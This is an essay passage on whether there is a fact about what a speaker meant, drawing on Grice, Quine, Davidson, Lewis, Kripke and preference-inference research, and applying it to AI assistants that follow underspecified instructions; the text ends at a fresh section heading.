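# Indeterminacy of Speaker Intent: Is There a Fact About What Was Meant?

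## What does it mean to ask whether there is a fact about what someone meant?

*Speaker meaning* is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. Philosophers of language disagree about what determines it. It may be the speaker's intentions, the public rules of the language, or something that speaker and listener work out between them. It is also possible that on some points the speaker had not settled what they meant, so there is no answer to find. Philosophers call this *indeterminacy*. It matters in practice to people who build AI systems to carry out instructions. Many of them aim at *intent alignment*. A system is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its user wants, as the researcher Paul Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021).

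Suppose a manager tells her assistant, "Clear the old files out of the shared folder before Friday." She wants to keep last year's invoices but forgot to say so. She doesn't care what order the assistant deletes the files in. The folder also contains a half-finished proposal by a colleague who has left the company. She has never thought about the proposal, but if the assistant asked whether to delete it, she would care about the answer.

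The invoices are an *unexpressed detail*, because she has decided what should happen to them but has not said so. The order of deletion is a *left-open detail*, since any reasonable choice will do. The proposal is an *unformed detail*, because she has not decided what should happen to it but would care once she saw the options. This division comes from *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interactive AI systems that calls the three gaps underexpressed, underconstrained and indeterminate, respectively. The survey defines them in terms of *intent*, the condition that a wish or intention places on the outcome. The manager's intent rules out any outcome in which the invoices are gone on Friday. It does not distinguish between orders of deletion, so every order satisfies it. It does not distinguish between keeping and deleting the proposal either, but she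 is not indifferent to that choice. If shown both options, she would accept one and reject the other, and would form the missing condition in doing so.

A detail is left open if she wouldn't care about it when asked, and unformed if the question would draw out a preference. She can leave a detail open without having thought about it, and she has probably never thought about the order of deletion. This makes the two kinds hard for other people, and sometimes for her, to tell apart. Ram and colleagues use "indeterminate" only for unformed details, but in the philosophers' sense it fits the order of deletion too, because there is no fact about whether she meant alphabetical order or oldest first. Nobody minds, since she gets what she asked for either way.

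### Grice's analysis

The manager's sentence has a meaning in English that stays the same whoever says it. This is called sentence meaning, and what a speaker means can differ from it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, though the sentence is about an ability.

Most later work on speaker meaning starts from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) first set aside the sense of "mean" in "Those spots mean measles". Nobody can say that the spots meant measles and then add that the patient didn't have measles. But someone can say that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and then add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Somebody meant something by the rings, and Grice wanted to know what it is to mean something in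 this second sense.

Grice built his answer by proposing a condition, finding a counterexample, and revising the condition. He first considered whether a person means something by an act if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience. But a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder may intend the detective to believe that its owner is the murderer, and he has not told the detective anything. So Grice added that the person must also intend the audience to recognize the intention, which the man with the handkerchief wants to hide. This is still too weak. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he intends this. He has openly let her know that John is dead, but it seems wrong to say that he meant it by presenting the head.

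In Grice's general formula, a person who means something by an utterance intends it to affect an audience in a certain way, and intends the effect to come about "by means of the recognition of this intention". The second condition distinguishes drawing a picture for someone from showing him a photograph. If you show Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X, he will suspect his wife whatever he thinks your motives are, just as he would if he had found the photograph lying about. If you draw him a picture of the same scene, he will suspect her only if he takes you to be informing him of something, and not just doodling.

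For instructions, the effect is something the hearer does. If I get a greedy visitor to leave my room by throwing a pound note out of the window, I have not meant anything by it, but if I point to the door, I have meant something, because I am relying on him to see what I want. Grice later revised his account of the effect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005). In his 1968 version, a speaker who issues an imperative intends the hearer to think that the speaker intends a certain result, and to adopt the same intention partly for that reason. This fits the manager well, since she wants the assistant to see that she intends the old files to go, and to set about deleting them partly because he sees this. If she had forced him to delete things by cutting the folder's storage quota, she might have ended up with the same tidy folder without meaning anything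 by it.

*Intentionalism* is the view that the speaker's intentions fix what an utterance means. On Grice's version, to ask what someone meant is to ask what effect they intended, so the question looks as factual as any other about a person's psychology. The words matter a great deal because the hearer uses them to recognize the intention, but they do not constitute it. Critics think public words do more than this. Reference works disagree about whether Grice also wanted to reduce sentence meaning to speaker meaning, though the answer doesn't affect the manager example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the priority of speaker meaning as part of a project of reduction, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the 1957 paper suggests a full reduction at most tentatively.

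Grice's analysis does not count everything a speaker wants as part of what she meant. If she took it for granted that the assistant would know to keep the invoices, she arguably meant "the old files except the invoices." If she was not thinking about the invoices when she spoke, she wanted to keep them but did not mean that by her words, because she was not relying on him to recognize any such intention. Grice also excluded further purposes, so if she wants a tidy folder in order to impress the auditors, that is not part of what she meant. Speaker meaning and intent can therefore differ, and an assistant who does exactly what she meant may still delete something she wanted.

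Near the end of the paper, Grice grants that speakers rarely form an explicit plan before a remark. Without one, we presume that they intend what people normally convey by such words, and we use the context to choose between readings. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes we ask the speaker afterward. In a few hard cases, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage in his own work, the speaker is not reporting a memory, and his answer is "more like a decision" about how readers should take the passage. If an answer about what one meant can be a decision, then on that point there was nothing beforehand for the answer to report. Grice thought the philosopher's case too special to make a vital difference, but the manager's answer about the proposal would also be a decision, and her situation is ordinary.

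### Not knowing, and nothing to know

When two incompatible accounts fit the evidence equally well, the evidence *underdetermines* the choice between them. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* calls the choice merely underdetermined if some fact makes one account true and the other false, and indeterminate if no such fact exists. Moore is thinking of all possible evidence, but for a single instruction it is enough to start with the evidence the assistant has and then add to it.

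Suppose a man can't tell from a woman's sentence whether she wants him to delete the invoices or keep them. He then finds a note in his mail in which she promised them to the accountant, or he asks her and she says, "Yes, of course, keep those." Either way, he has learned something that was already true of her when she first spoke.

Now suppose he tries the same with the proposal. Her old messages show that she liked the departed colleague, hates clutter, and once rescued a similar draft from deletion. If he also had a record of every thought she has ever had, he might be able to predict with some confidence what she would say if he asked. But he would not find an instruction or a wish about the proposal, because she never formed one. The extra evidence only improves his forecast of a decision she has yet to make. One might reply that a good enough forecast is all the fact anyone needs. That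 is a serious view, but it replaces the question of what she meant with the question of what she would have meant.

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, illustrates the difference with two cases. Someone can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60 and 70 percent full. Asked whether it is at least 65 percent full, she should say "I don't know". Asked whether it is *pretty* full, she will also avoid a yes or a no, but "I don't know" would now be misleading, because the questioner would conclude that she can't see the glass very well. A better view would not help her, and Dorr claims that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would avoid a yes or a no. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, makes a similar point about borderline cases of "tall". If we know a man's height and he is neither clearly tall nor clearly not, it is natural to say that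 we can't decide whether to count him as tall, and odd to say that we can't tell. The manager, asked about the proposal, would probably say "I hadn't thought about it", meaning that the question was undecided.

*Epistemicists* such as Timothy Williamson disagree. They hold that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot know, so our trouble with "pretty full" is ignorance. MacFarlane grants the hidden boundaries for the sake of argument. But he objects that speakers can use a word like "tall" to draw the line in many different places, and no one can work out from hidden facts about the common language which of those uses this speaker had in mind, or whether she had any.

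Even the phrase "nothing to know" needs care. "She meant the proposal to go" and "she meant the proposal to stay" can both be false, just as a person who has never heard of Utrecht neither wants to go there nor wants to avoid it. A puzzle arises only when we ask whether her instruction *covered* the proposal. She did ask for the old files to go, and the proposal is arguably an old file, so the answer seems to have to be either yes or no.

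Dorr's argument about the glass also applies to the folder. Suppose that it is indeterminate whether the instruction covered the proposal, and that nobody can know an indeterminate matter. Then the manager knows neither that it did nor that it didn't. Suppose also that she is not ignorant of anything here, where being ignorant of a fact means that the fact holds and you don't know it. Then the instruction cannot have covered the proposal, because she would be ignorant of that fact, and it cannot have failed to cover it, for the same reason. To avoid this contradiction, an epistemicist will drop the claim that she is not ignorant. Dorr wants to keep both that claim and the indeterminacy, and so has to drop the premise that nobody can know an indeterminate matter, which almost everyone who had written on the question found obvious. This is a real drawback, but it concerns the logic we use to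 describe the gap, and neither response would mean that the manager had a wish about the proposal.

### Every word, or just this point

Some arguments, if they work, establish *global* indeterminacy, which affects every word that anyone uses. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who meets speakers of an unknown language and has only their behavior to go on. If they accept a word whenever a rabbit is in view, "undetached rabbit part" fits as well as "rabbit" does. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* presents it, Quine's claim is that there is no uniquely right translation to find, and the same problem can arise for any term in any language.

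Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had shown only underdetermination. Evidence leaves rival theories open in physics too, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy. He argued that even if we settled on one total theory of nature, which would fix every physical fact, rival translations would still be possible. Much then depends on whether Quine was right that only facts about observable behavior bear on meaning.

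*Local* indeterminacy is much more limited. It means that a particular speaker had not settled a particular point. MacFarlane's evidence for it is easy to check. Suppose someone says that a group of children are tall. If asked whether that means tall for a third-grader in this school, in this class or in this city, the speaker will probably answer, "I don't know, I didn't really have any of those specifically in mind". A definite answer may well be a new decision made on the spot. Grice said the same about his philosopher, but here it happens in ordinary talk.

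"Old" has the same problem as "tall". In an example MacFarlane borrows from the philosopher Delia Graff Fara, one speaker calls a twenty-year-old dog "old for a dog" because it has lived remarkably long, and another says the same of a fourteen-year-old dog because it is in its old age. Similarly, a file might count as old because someone created it years ago, or because nobody has opened it for months. The manager may have had neither standard in mind, and the proposal could easily be old by one and not the other.

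One can accept local indeterminacy and think Quine was entirely wrong, because local indeterminacy requires only that people do not think of everything. If Quine was right, even the manager's wish to keep the invoices is open to rival readings, as are all her other thoughts. But this would hardly matter to the assistant. Quine allowed that translation works well enough in practice, and his rival readings all fit the same behavior. An assistant who takes the manager to be talking about undetached invoice parts will keep the same files. The proposal is different because the readings that her words and wishes leave open require different actions, and by Friday the assistant must either delete it or keep it.

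## Does a speaker's behavior fix what the speaker means?

Quine's translator has only the speakers' behavior to go on. When a rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai", her first guess at a translation is "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said.

Then she tests the guess. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she already knows that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. She points to a rabbit of a different color and asks "Gavagai?", and the man says "Evet". She points to an owl and asks again, and he says "York". Quine calls these responses assent and dissent. The *stimulus meaning* of a sentence is the set of sensory stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. If the stimulations that prompt the man to assent to or dissent from "Gavagai" prompt the translator to do the same with "Lo, a rabbit", the two sentences have the same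 stimulus meaning.

For Quine, the man's dispositions to assent and dissent are all the facts there are about what he means, as well as the best evidence she can get. Quine held that the physical facts must settle any real question. For example, once you know the average kinetic energy of a thing's molecules, there is nothing more to know about how hot it is. In translation, he took the relevant physical facts to be facts about observable behavior, so if two translations both fit those facts, neither is the right one.

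### From sentences to words

Quine's "argument from below" starts from the fact that two sentences can apply in the same situations even when their words refer to different things. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit. A second translator who suspects that the speakers don't believe in whole objects could write down "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", and nothing they assented to or dissented from would show he was wrong.

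Asking the speaker doesn't settle whether "gavagai" means whole rabbits or rabbit parts, because the translator has to ask in his language, and her question can also be translated in more than one way. Suppose she points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" If he says yes, the word seems to be about whole rabbits, since the ear and the foot are different parts. But the phrase she translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then yes is the right answer for rabbit parts too. An odd translation of one word can fit the speaker's answers if another word is also translated oddly.

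The British philosopher Gareth Evans looked for sentences where this kind of adjustment would fail. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, sets out Evans's best-known case. Suppose "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. If "white" applies to white things, then "white rabbit" is true of a brown rabbit's white foot, because the foot is white and is a rabbit part. If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, it wrongly excludes white houses. If it applies to parts of any white thing, "white rabbit" is again true of the brown rabbit's foot. Jerry Fodor added that an ear is an undetached part of a rabbit, so on this scheme "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" seems to be true, yet nobody would assent to it.

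Williams thinks the rabbit-part scheme can be repaired. He builds a semantic theory for a fragment of English. In this theory, "rabbit" applies to point-sized parts, sentences are true or false relative to a place as well as a time, and a special relation links the points that belong to one rabbit. If the technical objections can be met, he would accept that nothing settles whether "rabbit" applies to the points or to the whole animal. He finds this fairly harmless, because our ordinary idea of a rabbit doesn't settle the matter either. Still, Evans showed that a rival scheme has to be a worked-out theory of the whole language, which Quine never supplied.

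### A reshuffle that always works

A more general method, the *permutation argument*, does not depend on finding a clever substitute for rabbits. Williams illustrates it by swapping Billy and the Taj Mahal. The pattern is easier to see in a world that contains only Anna, Paris and the Moon, where each name is reassigned to the next object and the last name to the first.

| | Ordinary scheme | Reshuffled scheme |
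|---|---|---|
| "Anna" refers to | Anna | Paris |
| "Paris" refers to | Paris | the Moon |
| "The Moon" refers to | the Moon | Anna |
| "sings" applies to | Anna | Paris |
| "is old" applies to | Paris and the Moon | the Moon and Anna |

On the ordinary scheme, "Anna sings" is true because "sings" applies to Anna. On the reshuffled scheme, "Anna" refers to Paris and "sings" applies to Paris, so the sentence is still true. "Anna is old" is false on both schemes, because "is old" does not apply to Anna on the ordinary scheme or to Paris on the reshuffled one. The other four simple sentences also keep their truth values.

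In general, let φ be the rule that takes each object to its replacement. A name that ordinarily refers to *a* now refers to φ(*a*), and a predicate now applies to φ(*x*) exactly when it ordinarily applies to *x*. Since φ never replaces two objects with the same one, φ(*a*) is on a predicate's new list exactly when *a* was on its old one. "And", "or" and "not" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join, so they don't change. "Two things are old" keeps its truth value because the new list is as long as the old one. For "lives in", we replace the pair (Anna, Paris) with the pair (Paris, the Moon).

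Watching what happens when the facts change doesn't distinguish the two schemes. The reshuffled "sings" applies to whatever replaces a singer, so if Anna stops singing, "Anna sings" becomes false on both schemes. Williams proves the result for much richer languages, with tense, possibility, and words like "I" and "now".

The proof is sound, but the conclusion about reference depends on the further premise that a theory of meaning only has to get whole sentences right. Someone who thinks "Anna sings" expresses a proposition containing Anna herself can reject the reshuffled scheme, because its proposition contains Paris. As Williams points out, they then have to explain what makes it true that the speaker expressed the proposition containing Anna, and the leading accounts don't distinguish between propositions that finely.

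Anna's friends will protest that they know whom they mean. The American philosopher John Searle objected to Quine along these lines. If reference is indeterminate for the translator, it is indeterminate for the speaker too, yet we seem to know what we mean, and not in the way a translator knows it. A defender of Quine can reply that "By 'Anna' I mean Anna" is also true on the reshuffled scheme, since the scheme reshuffles "mean" along with everything else, so the speaker's words can't distinguish between the two schemes. But Searle's point was that she has more than her words to go on, and Quine ruled that out at the start by admitting only facts that an observer could gather. Many people will think this is a reason to doubt Quine's starting point, and I doubt that anything in his argument would change their minds. Such self-knowledge is limited, though, since the manager can know in this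 way that she wants the invoices kept but can't learn anything about the proposal.

McGinn argues in *Difficulties with Indeterminacy* that we can ask whether "gavagai" means *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit part* only if these are two distinct, definite meanings. So the argument for indeterminacy can't show that meanings themselves are indefinite. At most it shows that nothing ties a word to one of them. That seems right, but it doesn't help much if we want to know what a speaker meant, because that question is about the tie between her words and a meaning.

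### Whole sentences

We can reshuffle what words refer to without changing any sentence's truth value. Quine's "argument from above" has the stronger conclusion that a sentence can be true on one acceptable translation and false on another.

Suppose that two translators accept the same theory of the world, A. They know of another theory, B, that fits every possible observation equally well but differs from A on things nobody can observe, and both find it too strange to believe. They translate a foreigner's scientific beliefs and match up all his observation sentences in the same way, but one takes him to believe A and the other takes him to believe B. Nothing he would assent to or dissent from when looking at the world decides between the two translations.

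This adds detail to Quine's answer to Chomsky's charge that translation is merely underdetermined. Both translators accept A, and they still disagree about the foreigner. Robert Kirk replied with a dilemma, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The argument depends on the premise that matching observation sentences exhausts the facts about translation. If Quine takes this premise from the argument from below, he has no independent argument. If he doesn't, the conclusion doesn't follow. Chomsky's objection therefore remains strong for anyone who thinks facts about the foreigner's brain could also count.

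### Solving for belief and meaning together

Quine's student Donald Davidson gave his interpreter slightly more evidence. She can tell when a speaker *holds a sentence true*, even though she doesn't yet know what it means. A German speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, partly because of what the words mean in his language and partly because of what he believes about the weather. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief if she knew the other, but she knows neither. This is the problem of *radical interpretation*.

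Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should read people as largely rational and largely right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically, which lets her find the structure of his sentences. She also assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place, especially about things in plain view. If he says "Es regnet" when it is raining, he probably believes that it is raining, so the sentence is probably true when it rains. She then checks this against his other sentences, and supposes that he has made a mistake if that makes more sense of him.

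For Davidson, charity is a requirement of interpretation, not a kindness to the speaker. He thought that a creature whose sounds showed no rational pattern at all would have no beliefs for an interpreter to get wrong.

Rival theories remain. Davidson considered a speaker who says "blue" of things that most people call green, such as emeralds. You can take her to mean green, in which case her beliefs about emeralds are true, or blue, in which case she has false beliefs about their color. Either works if you adjust the rest of your interpretation to match. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature. A Fahrenheit thermometer reads 212 in boiling water and a Celsius one reads 100. You can use either scale as long as you keep to it, and there is still a fact about how hot the water is. In the same way, he held, rival interpretations use different notations to describe the same real structure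 in the speaker's behavior.

I find the comparison with temperature scales convincing as long as the interpreter only wants to describe and predict. It is less convincing if the interpreter wants to help. Suppose there is an emerald and a sapphire on the table, and the speaker asks for "the blue one." If she means green, the interpreter should hand her the emerald. If she means blue and is wrong about emeralds, she has asked for a blue stone, and only the sapphire is blue. The choice between interpretations can therefore change what the interpreter should do, while the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes what anyone should do.

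### More constraints, or none

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that interpreters could do better with more constraints. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on inside his head, and want to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis proposed six principles in 1974:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, given his circumstances, with some room for error.
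- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he tries to assert only what he thinks is very probably true.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow in a simple and uniform way from a finite set of rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in how he is disposed to speak.
- The triangle principle: what he means and believes stays the same whichever language we report it in.

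Lewis allowed that some mild indeterminacy would remain, such as between rabbits and their time-slices. But he denied that two interpretations could satisfy all six principles perfectly and still attribute radically different beliefs and desires to Karl. If someone found such a pair, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

Hilary Putnam used a version of the permutation argument to argue that adding constraints cannot fix what words refer to, because any constraint we add is more words, which can be reinterpreted too. Lewis answered that some candidates for reference are better than others whatever we say about them, because they are more *natural*. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" provides an example. It applies to things that are green until some time *t* and blue after it. If *t* is still in the future, everything a speaker has said so far is consistent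 with "green" meaning grue. Saul Kripke later raised a similar doubt about whether anything in the speaker's mind settles the meaning. For Lewis, "green" means green because green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. Rabbits are likewise a better candidate for reference than undetached rabbit parts.

This rules out the bizarre candidates if some properties are objectively more natural than others, which Lewis took as a basic fact. It helps much less in the manager's case, because "created years ago" and "unopened for months" are both sensible ways for a file to be old, and neither looks much more natural than the other.

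Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, as we do for a pot on the burner. We can assume that it will work as designed, as we do for an alarm clock. Or we can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as a rational agent and working out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. We predict people and good chess computers this way. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in a way that this stance usefully predicts. The patterns in a person's behavior are real, but there can be more than one good way to describe them. If two sets of beliefs and desires predict her behavior equally well, there may be no further fact about which set is hers, so Dennett did not look for a constraint that would break every tie.

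### Any behavior, any goal

Machine-learning researchers face a practical version of Davidson's problem. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system watches what a person does and infers what she wants. Researchers already knew that behavior doesn't fully determine the goal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every score in a goal doesn't change the best action. Several goals can also explain the same behavior in one setting, but if the person always acts optimally, watching her in enough different settings will distinguish them.

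*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) added a more serious problem, which arises because people do not act optimally. The paper divides a person into a *reward function*, R, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into behavior, with all her biases included. Her behavior, or *policy*, π, is what she does in every situation. The system is given π and has to recover R from p(R) = π. But for any π and any R, there is a planner that makes the equation true, namely the one that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

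Suppose the system has watched the manager sort two kinds of file. She always keeps invoices and always deletes duplicates. Three of the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe would look like this:

| Pair | Her goal | How she decides | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 point for keeping an invoice or deleting a duplicate, 0 for the reverse | Picks the highest score | Keep invoices, delete duplicates |
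| Anti-rational | −1 point for keeping an invoice or deleting a duplicate, 0 for the reverse | Picks the lowest score | Delete invoices, keep duplicates |
| Indifferent | 0 points for everything | Follows a fixed habit | Anything will do |

All three pairs predict exactly what she does. More observation won't help, because all three would still fit even if the system had data on what she would do in every situation. Asking her won't help either, because saying "Please keep the invoices" is one more action that all three pairs predict. An anti-rational manager, for example, would ask for the opposite of what she wants.

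Unlike Quine's rival translations, these pairs call for different actions from the assistant. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, contrasts this with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are equally good to use. A helper who attributes the wrong goal to the manager will delete her invoices. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify the danger with a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues. A system's regret is the difference between the best it could have achieved and what it does achieve. If the system knows nothing about R, then whatever it does, there is some R for which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

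Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple hypotheses, which is how scientists usually deal with silly ones, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. The three pairs in the table are about as short as any pair could be, because a few extra instructions will build each of them from the behavior itself. Adding two minus signs to the true pair would also turn it into one with the opposite goal. A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than any of the pairs in the table, because it has to include her biases and their sizes. An accurate planner would have to contain facts like those from one experiment, in which people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

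Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are simple, given a reasonable choice of programming language. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible pair is more complex.

If we assume perfect rationality, behavior in enough varied settings does fix the goal, apart from harmless rescaling, as Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016. But people aren't perfectly rational. A weaker assumption is that they are *noisily* rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that they choose better actions more often. This assumption rules out the anti-rational manager, but when people make the same mistake again and again, it wrongly implies that they like the result. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modeled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the bias and the preferences together.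 Later work, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

Each of these approaches adds something that doesn't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*, and they think people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Charity and rationalization, the principles discussed by Davidson and Lewis, are assumptions of this kind, and without them the theorem applies to human interpreters too.

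### Looking inside

Perhaps the trouble is that all this relies on behavior. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) applies radical interpretation to AI systems. Davidson's interpreter had only behavior, and Lewis's had physical facts about Karl that nobody could really collect, but we can know nearly everything about an AI system's computation. Chalmers proposes that researchers use these computational facts, along with facts about the system's surroundings, to work out its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess".

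Whether such states count as real beliefs and desires is disputed, so Chalmers allows for looser versions that do not require a mind, in the sense that even a thermostat has a goal.

Chalmers draws on two ideas to say what an internal state represents. The first is information, on which a state represents cats if it tends to occur when there are cats. The second is use, on which a state represents cats if it leads to behavior directed at cats. He notes that use alone often leaves several answers open, so theorists increasingly combine the two. Kenneth Li and colleagues did something like this with a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained a classifier to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. Then they altered that activity so that it corresponded to a white tile on a square instead of a black one, and the network's moves changed to suit a white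 tile. Someone who saw only the moves would have had a much weaker case that the network was keeping track of the board.

Goals are harder to identify, because classifiers of this kind need examples for which researchers already know the right answer. Researchers know where the tiles are, but they have no independent list of a network's goals. Some newer systems write out their reasoning, including their goals, but Chalmers warns that this text often misdescribes what is going on inside them.

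Inner facts would still help with the manager's three pairs. A fixed habit and a search for the best-scoring action are different processes, so a good enough look inside could tell the indifferent reading from the rational one. The anti-rational reading is harder to tell from the rational one, because a system that picks the lowest score may differ from one that picks the highest only by a minus sign. But Chalmers thinks that tending to do what you believe will bring something about is plausibly part of what it is to desire it. If that is right, a state that reliably makes the manager keep her invoices can't be a desire to delete them, and the minus signs are only a difference of notation.

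The principle helps much less with ordinary failings. Suppose the manager says every month that she wants to clear out her old drafts, but she always keeps them. She may want them gone and be bad at clearing them out, or she may want to keep them and just be saying what a tidy person would say. On either reading she mostly acts on her desires, so someone who wants to help her has to decide whether the mistake is in what she says or in what she does.

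## Does anything in a speaker's mind fix how an instruction applies to new cases?

Quine's translator could not settle what a speaker meant from the outside. In *Philosophical Investigations*, the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) described a case where looking inside the speaker's mind doesn't seem to settle it either. A teacher trains a pupil to write out number series on command. When told "+1", the pupil writes the natural numbers, and he passes tests on this and other series up to 1000. Then the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

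The teacher protests that the pupil was meant to add two. The pupil thought he was doing that, and says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he got all of them right. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as the rest of us would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip toward the wrist.

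The teacher will want to say that he already meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein lets him say so, but asks whether he also meant 1868 to follow 1866, and 100036 to follow 100034. He can't have thought of every step, since there are infinitely many. Teacher and pupil disagree about what follows from a sentence like "always write the next number but one" when they reach a new number, so the teacher can't settle the matter by saying that he meant this sentence and every step follows from it. Wittgenstein thinks "I already knew" means something like "If you had asked me then, I would have said 1002." He compares it to claiming that you would have jumped in to save a man if he had fallen into the water, which can be true even if you weren't thinking about water.

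### Kripke's skeptic

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned this into a general argument that there are no facts about what anyone means. He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it. Suppose you have done plenty of addition, but only with numbers below 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A skeptic tells you that you should have said 5. He has no quarrel with your arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

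- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every answer you have ever given fits both functions. If you meant quus, and you want to go on using the word as before, 5 is the right answer.

The skeptic admits that this idea is wild, but asks what fact about you makes it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* reports that Kripke put "no behaviorist limitations" on the answer, so Searle's complaint against Quine, that a speaker has more than her words to go on, doesn't apply here. The skeptic also grants you a perfect memory and a full view of your own mind. If you still can't find the fact, he concludes that there isn't one, which makes this an argument for indeterminacy and not just for underdetermination. He asks about the past only because he needs words that mean something now to ask the question, but if nothing fixed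 your meaning then, nothing fixes it now.

The skeptic argues that instructions you gave yourself don't settle what you meant. You never told yourself to answer 125 to this problem, because by hypothesis it has never come up. You may have learned a general procedure for adding x and y, which is to count out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, push them together and count the result. The skeptic replies that by "count" you perhaps meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. If you cite another rule to say what you meant by "count", he will reinterpret that one.

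Mental images don't fix how an instruction applies either. You can picture two heaps of marbles, but there is more than one way to apply that picture to a new problem. Any special feeling that goes with meaning plus would, like a headache, have no bearing on what you should say about 68 and 57. Plus is the simpler hypothesis, but simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the skeptic denies that there is such a fact. Lewis would have said that quus is less natural than plus, just as grue is less natural than green, though Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness covers both colors and mathematical functions.

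### What the speaker would have answered

Wittgenstein's teacher could point out that he would have said 1002 if anyone had asked what comes after 1000. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Perhaps meaning addition by "plus" is likewise a *disposition* to answer with the sum.

One standard objection to the dispositional account is that our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The skeptic can therefore redefine quus to match plus for every number you could handle and give 5 for the rest. You might reply that you would give the sum if you had a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke answered that nobody knows what you would do in that condition, and you might go insane. If you add that you would still be carrying out your intentions about "plus",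 you assume there is already a fact about what you meant by it, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

Simon Blackburn defended the dispositional view by pointing out that an ordinary glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. Nobody thinks you have the potential to become world chess champion just because you would beat Magnus Carlsen if you had such a brain.

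The objection seems right about infinite functions but matters very little for instructions. Nobody will ever carry out an order that involves those numbers, so a speaker's dispositions could still fix how an instruction applies in every case anyone will reach.

The other standard objection matters more, because it concerns mistakes. Suppose a woman always forgets to carry, and says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that she means plus and gets the sum wrong. But if the answers she would give determine what she means, then she means some other function and gets it right. Jared Warren tried to meet this objection in 2020 by counting only what people do when they are clearheaded, and requiring their wrong answers to become a vanishing share of the total as they do more sums. This deals with slips made when drunk or tired. But according to the encyclopedia, Warren also needs to show that a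 clearheaded person who gives the sum is thereby answering correctly. She might mean some variant of quus and be reliably wrong about it, and it is hard to rule this out without assuming that she means plus.

### Facts about meaning that need no further basis

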